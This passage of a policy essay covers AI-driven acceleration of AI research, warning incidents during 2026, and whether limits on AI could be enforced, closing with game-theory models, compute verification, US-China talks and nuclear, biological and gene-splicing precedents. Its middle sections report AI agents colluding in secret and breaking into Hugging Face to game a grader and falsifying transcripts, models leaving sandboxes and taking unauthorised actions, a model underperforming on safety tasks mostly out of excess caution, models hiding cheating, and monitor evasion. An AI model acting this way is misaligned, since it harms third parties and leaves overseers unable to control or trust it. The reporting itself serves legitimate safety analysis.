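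Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It also depends on models that the public had not seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi allows that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Such an outsider would have missed the acceleration, and even people in the field underestimated it. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

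By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index had risen steadily, and it attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

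Kavukcuoglu may have meant AI that assists researchers, which can contribute to every gain without speeding them up. Or the company's view may have changed within two months. Amodei described a drastic acceleration across the industry, but METR's finding supports this only in Anthropic's case. A government relying on Google's October figures would have seen no reason to hurry, while one relying on Anthropic's would have been alarmed.

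### A threshold at 1.9

Anthropic's policy had already defined dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes its two conditions. Progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research. In August the company did not believe it had reached this threshold. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

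Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She adds that a naive extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic decided days later that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that nobody who had read METR's report could say so with confidence. Anthropic has a partial defence, because METR's estimate covered a somewhat more capable internal model. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

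The company had chosen a measure and a threshold beforehand, and outsiders had gone in to check. The result was almost exactly at the threshold, and people still could not agree whether it had been reached. Such a threshold needs a margin wide enough to cover measurement error, and somebody other than the company to decide borderline cases.

### The warning of summer 2026

The clearest warning so far came when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of the attack. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart, and some had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Stuck agents found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages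 and files, and around 700 joined the attack.

Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they wrongly reasoned that the program grading their work would reject an answer they had cheated to get, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the grading worked rather than to get the answers. A few agents refused to take part. METR found that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, but about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small passages that agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to fool the grader.

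There were signs well before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity brought down an internal system in early July, the people who responded did not realise what the messages meant. They repaired the system and the tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

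OpenAI noticed something wrong about six weeks before the attack, but wasted that time because the information did not reach the people in charge. The company also had monitors that could have read the agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

Anthropic took even longer to notice one of its own incidents. Its models had gained access to real companies' systems during four tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the earliest case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If capability doubles every four months and danger shows at a quarter of the harmful level, the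 warning period is eight months, and a sign that goes unnoticed for seven uses up nearly all of it.

Outsiders learned only part of what happened at OpenAI. METR's team spent six days on the premises, where it examined a week that OpenAI had chosen and answered questions that OpenAI had agreed to. The team did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. It had so much material to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

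The attack changed policy mostly inside companies. It led to OpenAI's first pause and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told two Democratic members of the House that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities". But more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Congress had not passed any of the proposed limits on frontier AI.

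### Can a test settle the matter?

Plans to stop when evidence of danger appears depend heavily on tests, since nobody wants to wait for a more serious attack. Recent test results look encouraging. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that a model is not supposed to leave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

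However, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Either better training or better recognition of tests would explain the lower rate of escapes. The institute and Anthropic have already disagreed about which explains the improvement in newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

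Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it has recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found this awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

Test results can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. A model that believes a real company is part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid. During the British institute's tests of Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment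 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A model may also do less than it can. On 4 November OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had been covertly underperforming on some safety research. Researchers had given it coding tasks with the same technical content, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and 16% under the other, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

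OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities from people deciding whether to release it. Excessive caution is the simplest explanation for the gap, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* supports this with figures. Leaving out the cases where Astra openly refused narrowed the gap only slightly, to 5 points. When researchers also left out every case in which its reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

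Even if Astra meant no harm, a tripwire would have had trouble detecting a dangerous ability in it. Tests for such an ability depend on the model trying, and Astra sometimes was not. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which this happened. OpenAI had already conceded in Astra's system card, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if the model deliberately held back, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

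Bad results are still informative. When a model breaks out of a sandbox or cheats during a test, examiners learn that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which all five leading models cheated and, when asked, admitted it less than half the time. Good results prove much less, because the model may have recognised the test or held back. This is a particular problem for if-then commitments, which allow the developer to continue after a good result.

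Developers can find faults by using a model as well as by testing it. OpenAI's staff discovered Astra's poor work this way, and one of them lost several days on a project before switching to another model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier model whose failures also appeared during limited internal use, after pre-release tests had missed them. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. This works well for faults that do limited damage but poorly for catastrophic ones, because people find the fault only when the model acts on it.

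Monitoring could catch a fault sooner if monitors can follow what a model is doing, but the British institute is finding this harder. In May its researchers described how oversight was likely to erode without intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that its November model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards.

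### Did the warnings work?

Supporters of slowing down can read 2026 as a year in which warnings came early and people partly heeded them. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage and convinced company leaders who had favoured speed. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model acted without permission and misreported its actions in tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. When another research model reached the internet on 20 September, monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI had taken more than a week.

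Supporters of a ban can use the same events to argue that the warnings were not enough. OpenAI had spent August strengthening its defences, but a model still got through them in September. After the alarm, the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The company released Astra two weeks after its staff first noticed the poor work on safety research, and had not found the cause of the problem by November. Every measure that slowed a company was voluntary, and the company could reverse it.

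Supporters of slowing down have the better account of the past year. Serious faults appeared in models too weak to do catastrophic harm, contrary to the fear that there would be no warning at all. But the warnings led to action within days or weeks only where someone already had the power to act, which in practice meant the companies. Legislators would need either a much longer warning or powers prepared in advance. The record also covers only faults that people detected. A model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would have produced the same test results as a safe one.

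## Could a limit be enforced?

A limit on AI could fail because governments do not want to comply, because nobody can check whether others are complying, or because better methods let people build dangerous systems without breaking it. These problems need different remedies. Better inspections would not persuade a government that expects to win the race, and even a government that wanted a limit might refuse one if it couldn't see what its rival was doing.

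### Does each state gain by cheating?

The usual argument against a treaty is that each side would gain by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by building no matter what the other does, so both build. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes the passage and disputes it.

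An example with invented numbers shows when the AI race fits this description. Suppose that a state gains 10 if it alone builds superintelligence and people keep control of it, that every state loses 100 if people lose control, and that both states get 0 if both hold back. If the probability of losing control is p, building alone is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, which is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If p is higher, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too, out of self-interest.

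If the rival builds anyway, holding back gives little protection, because a failure in the rival's laboratory still costs everyone 100. Suppose also that a state loses 10 if its rival succeeds alone, that two successful builders come out even on average, and that a race raises the risk because both sides hurry. The average results for one state would be:

| Risk of losing control | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
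|---|---|---|
| 5%, or 7% in a race | hold back 0, build 4.5 | hold back −14.5, build −7 |
| 20%, or 25% in a race | hold back 0, build −12 | hold back −28, build −25 |

At 5%, each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each state does best by copying the other, so either mutual restraint or a race would last as long as both states expected it to. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma and considers it a better description of superintelligence than the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it also makes war between great powers more likely.

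The 9% threshold depends entirely on the invented payoffs. If losing control had a payoff of -1,000 instead of -100, building alone would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 1%. The example also shows that one optimistic government is enough to start a race. If one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build, and the second will build in response. AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ by at least that much.

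### When would a state choose to pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues work out the conditions more generally. In their model, a leading state and a lagging state each decide once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control of its AI is worth 1 − W, where W is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser benefits just as much. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that wins after pausing has none.

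Let w be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Let σ be the uncertainty of the contest, so that when σ is small even a slight lead almost guarantees victory, and let b = 0.15/σ be the advantage gained by racing. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−b)) × (1 − w) − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^b − 1) × (1 − w) − 1.

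For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with σ at 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If both governments think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, they race. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect of each other. In between, they are in the trust dilemma, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A smaller prize makes a pause easier, since the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W falls to 0.7. Greater uncertainty about the contest also makes a pause easier, since doubling σ lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

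A big lead can make the leader willing to pause but the laggard reluctant to join. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning an even contest, it will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1. The laggard will join only if C is at least 3.7, because it has more to gain by catching up while the leader waits. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If the American government gets far ahead before negotiating, China may therefore be less willing to agree.

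The model's "moratorium" is also much weaker than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but without risk. For equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, the result applies to a lasting ban only if both governments value the present situation about as much as an even chance of winning safely. The model also assumes that pausing makes safe development possible, which Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute for any pause of a few years.

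Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model. It assumes that both governments agree on how harmful losing control would be, that no third country can join the race, and that the race ends when somebody wins. They expect more competitors would make a pause harder. The model also leaves out inspections, although they note that poor verification could defeat a pause that both states wanted.

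Their argument that governments increasingly fear losing control is weaker. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and summits, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. This is a reason to check their account of the politics against what governments have done since, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

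Other theorists also find that cooperation depends on the size of the shared danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, adds risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. That is true if both governments take the danger seriously enough and can count on each other. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. A government that believes this puts W close to 1, where a pause is hardest to justify.

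### What inspectors could see

A government in a trust dilemma wants evidence that its rival is holding back. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. How well such limits would work depends on what they apply to.

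Chips are the best starting point for enforcement. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and few companies can make them, so governments could register new ones as they leave the factory. Finding chips already in use is harder. To do it, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Under their proposal, the United States and China would also keep their own means of checking, so neither would have to rely on an international body's findings.

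Electricity use can reveal a large training run but not a small one. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. From that and the MIRI treaty's figures for the chip's speed and price, one can estimate what a secret developer would need to finish a training run in six months:

| Operations in the run | H100 chips | Power for the chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 60 | 40 kilowatts | $2 million |
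| 10²⁵ | 600 | 400 kilowatts | $20 million |
| 10²⁶ | 6,000 | 4 megawatts | $200 million |
| 10²⁷ | 60,000 | 40 megawatts | $2 billion |

Cooling and other equipment would increase the power needed, and newer chips would reduce it. An electricity company would probably notice 40 megawatts going to an undeclared building, and a satellite might detect the cooling plant. But an ordinary factory can use 400 kilowatts, so inspectors could enforce the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations only if they also knew where the chips were. That is why the MIRI treaty would track even fairly small clusters. Merkle's worry about a few violators therefore applies mainly to the smaller runs in the table.

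Inspectors who find the chips still have to work out what the chips are being used for. The treaty would still allow inference, which means running a finished model, but would ban much training. The two are hard to tell apart because developers now do a lot of training by having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and adjusting it according to the results. During such training the chips spend much of their time running the model, as they would for customers. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on chips to show which is happening, but engineers would have to develop these. Until then inspectors would need continuous physical access, which could expose trade and military secrets.

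A developer could also spread training over many small sites. Forty sites with 15 chips each could together complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in six months, and each would be below the treaty's limit of 16 chips. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, and buying 600 chips might attract attention, but better methods of distributed training would make this easier. Stolen models are even harder to find. A thief can keep the files on ordinary storage devices, and inspectors might learn of the theft only when somebody ran the model at scale.

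New algorithms are probably the hardest to police, since a researcher can work one out on paper and test it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies could also watch for well-known researchers who suddenly changed jobs or stopped publishing. These methods would work better against a large secret programme than against a few people with a good idea. Governments would also have to question scientists who had done nothing wrong.

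Scher and colleagues propose punishing violators caught by inspectors with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, acting to "disrupt" the project, which could mean sabotage or force. A small country might give in to this pressure from the United States and China. If one of those two cheated, the other could not safely attack its data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. It would mostly have to rely on economic pressure and the threat of resuming its own development.

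### How long would a compute limit last?

Even with perfect inspections, a fixed limit on computing would protect people only temporarily, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If training a dangerous model takes D operations today, the limit is L operations, and better methods divide the requirement by r every year, training that model becomes legal after log(D/L) / log(r) years.

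Suppose, for illustration, that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today. Scher and colleagues estimate that the requirement currently falls to a third each year (r = 3). At that rate, the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ would keep the model out of reach for 6.3 years, and a limit at the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ would do so for 4.2 years. Another advance like the transformer would shorten each period by about two years. If AI sped up research enough to cut the requirement to a tenth each year, the original periods would shrink to three years and two years.

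Slowing research would make the limit last longer. If a research ban reduced r to 1.5, the treaty's limit would hold for 17 years. A ban on superintelligence meant to last for decades would therefore depend on restricting research, the activity that inspectors are least able to observe. Governments could also keep lowering the limit, but then they would have to track ever smaller clusters. Once 10²⁴ operations were enough to train a dangerous model, about 60 H100s could do it in six months. Inspectors would then have to search for machines that fit in a basement, the sort of enforcement Postrel warned about in her reply to Joy.

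The starting figure is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. If r is 3, each factor of ten changes the result by about 2.1 years. A compute limit is more useful for a slowdown of a few years than for a permanent ban, unless people use those years to solve the safety problem or find a better way to enforce the limit.

### How far behind is China?

Without a treaty, the United States can limit its own companies, but Amodei warns that China will pull ahead if they slow down by more than their lead. Estimates of the lead vary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, and suggests adding two months because American companies often keep their best models private for a while. Trump gave a higher estimate in September, saying the United States was ahead by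 "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The lead is not fixed, however, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. They can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They can also adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, or wait until training data gets cheaper. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding behind the leader.

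The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about six and a half of those months. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have fewer advances to copy. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from in that time, and the gap might hardly change. But such a delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the American laboratories.

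These figures rest on little evidence, and efforts to prevent copying could change them. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around these defences. If the defences hold, Chinese companies will fall further behind but will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

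Even if Chinese companies did not slow down, a seven-month lead would be long enough for Amodei's proposed wait. The limited size of the lead is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by one country than against a short delay, which looks even more feasible under Trump's larger estimate.

Supporters of pacing often want to extend the US lead first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer, and they seemed to assume that a larger lead was always better. A government with no target can keep postponing a slowdown however far ahead it gets.

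### Chips as a bargaining tool

American export controls could support a limit in two ways. Amodei intends them to preserve the lead that American companies would use up by slowing down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes using the threat of throttling to get a deal in which both sides slow down, because China won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place.

The controls seem to give the United States some leverage. China can buy nothing more advanced than the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, and can buy that only under licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules that also restrict what Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

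But leverage produces an agreement only if the United States is willing to offer something in return. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, accepting a limit won't get them lifted. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that the language of "arms control" could be used to make existing inequalities permanent, and says China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology. This is partly propaganda, but the laggard in the game-theory model has the same reason to refuse a limit.

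Export controls may also make later inspections harder. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Inspectors can trace Nvidia chips through the company's sales records, but to trace Chinese-made chips they would need access to Chinese factories. China would be more likely to grant that access under a treaty than under sanctions.

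### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

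The meeting did produce two written commitments. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement also mentions the dialogue and says AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these commitments include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development.

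Before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

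Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. This is the most specific promise from the talks, but no written statement includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise extends a 2024 understanding, in which the two countries affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It concerns how armies use AI and would not limit how powerful the models become.

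No known agreement between the two governments, written or spoken, limits training runs, chips, research or model capabilities. The incident channel could still help. In a trust dilemma, governments need a reason to think that the danger is real and that the other side sees it too, and honest reports of escaped agents would provide one. China has incidents of its own to report. In a December article for *Foreign Affairs*, Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, lists Tencent among the companies whose agents have hacked into computer systems. But the channel would build little trust if either government used it only to report incidents that were already public.

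Other governments want more than the two leading powers have agreed to. At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026) recounts these events in *Statement*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, and calls on every country to keep companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

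Countries can set conditions for access to their markets without waiting for the United States or China, and a large market such as the European Union might persuade companies to comply. Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now and proposes an international body to set standards, like those in global finance. Its standards could give countries a common test for admitting AI products. But a company can train a model and use it internally without selling it abroad, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so controlling market access would not be enough to stop the most dangerous work.

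## What earlier limits on technology achieved

No government has agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes, but governments and scientists have tried to restrict other dangerous technologies, with mixed results. Strong evidence of danger did not guarantee success. By 1946 the world had seen what atomic bombs could do, yet the first attempt to control them failed within a year. In 1974 biologists paused gene splicing over a purely theoretical danger, and nearly everyone complied.

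### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. A panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had drafted the plan for the State Department. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the panel doubted that inspections alone would work. It wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed.

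Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that his government was asking the Russians to show their only two cards before it decided whether to continue the game. A treaty on AI could draw the same objection if one country had to declare its computer chips before the other gave anything up.

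The Soviet reply, five days later, was just as lopsided. It would have required every country to destroy its atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any, and to punish violators under its own laws. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union abstained, and it could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

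Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, as saying forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that President Truman would not either. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

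Both governments understood the danger and built the weapons anyway, so a frightening accident may not be enough to produce a treaty on AI. But more modest limits followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants, and a 1968 treaty commits most countries to do without nuclear weapons. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which ended without a bomb.

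*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, by the blogger Signore Galilei (2026), concludes that targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this for countries that were behind, but the leaders were slower to limit themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, when each could already destroy the other. A proposed freeze had failed in 1964, partly because military missiles and space rockets looked alike and the Soviet Union refused inspections. The 1972 cap depended on a change in engineering, since by then missiles sat in underground silos and American satellites could distinguish them from space rockets.

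### A ban that one side broke from the start

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. The evidence that these weapons could kill on a huge scale was strong but mostly secret. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, American field trials had shown their power, and Nixon was partly trying to mislead poorer countries into thinking the weapons weren't worth the effort. The biologist Matthew Meselson had made a franker argument to his neighbour Henry Kissinger, Nixon's security adviser. As Dyson tells it in The New York Review of Books, it was hard to imagine the United States ever wanting to use such weapons, but terrorists might well get hold of them. The country was giving up little, because it had a nuclear arsenal to deter attacks.

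Britain soon followed, and the 1972 convention banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it that April, although it had already decided to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. Five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories took part, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine company set up in 1973. Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that about half its staff developed weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes, so an inspector who saw only the second group would have found ordinary medical research.

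Joy had taken encouragement from the American decision, but Moscow's reaction to it is a serious problem for his argument. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs this reaction from defectors, memoirs and interviews, since the official papers are still secret. Some Soviet officials thought biological weapons were pointless compared with nuclear ones, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme, probably answered that the Americans had lied and moved their work into companies and universities. Meanwhile, leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew the army would pay for it.

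The United States had encouraged the suspicion with a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call this "a horrendous mistake". Inspections of American laboratories might have helped the doubters in Moscow, though Smirnov and the biologists would still have had reasons to continue. Joy thought that a leading country could safely stop alone because its research would otherwise arm its enemies. But the Soviet scientists did not need American weapons research, because they learned gene splicing largely from openly published work.

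In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The first defector from the programme reached the West only in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Several plans for limiting AI rely on whistleblowers, as Joy's did, but thousands of people kept this forbidden programme going for nearly two decades. They lived in a police state, so the precedent is more worrying for a secret government AI project than for an American company.

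The convention was still worth having. The American and British programmes ended, and no country is known to have used these weapons on a large scale since. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not say whether Russia has kept part of its programme, because the military institutes remain closed to outsiders.

### The gene-splicing pause

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. No one had been hurt, and the likelihood of harm was unknown. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked biologists everywhere to hold off from the riskiest kinds of DNA-splicing experiments.

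About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. They matched precautions to risk. Routine work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while more dangerous work needed sealed rooms or bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it paid for. Dyson calls the guidelines voluntary, which was true for private companies, but a university that ignored them could lose its grants.

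The NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years, as experiments found none of the feared effects. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria. Dyson reported that no serious health hazard had arisen in 25 years. Either the precautions worked or there was little danger in the first place. Most biologists came to think their first fears were exaggerated. The pause looks reasonable in either case, because it was short and gave people time to find safer methods.

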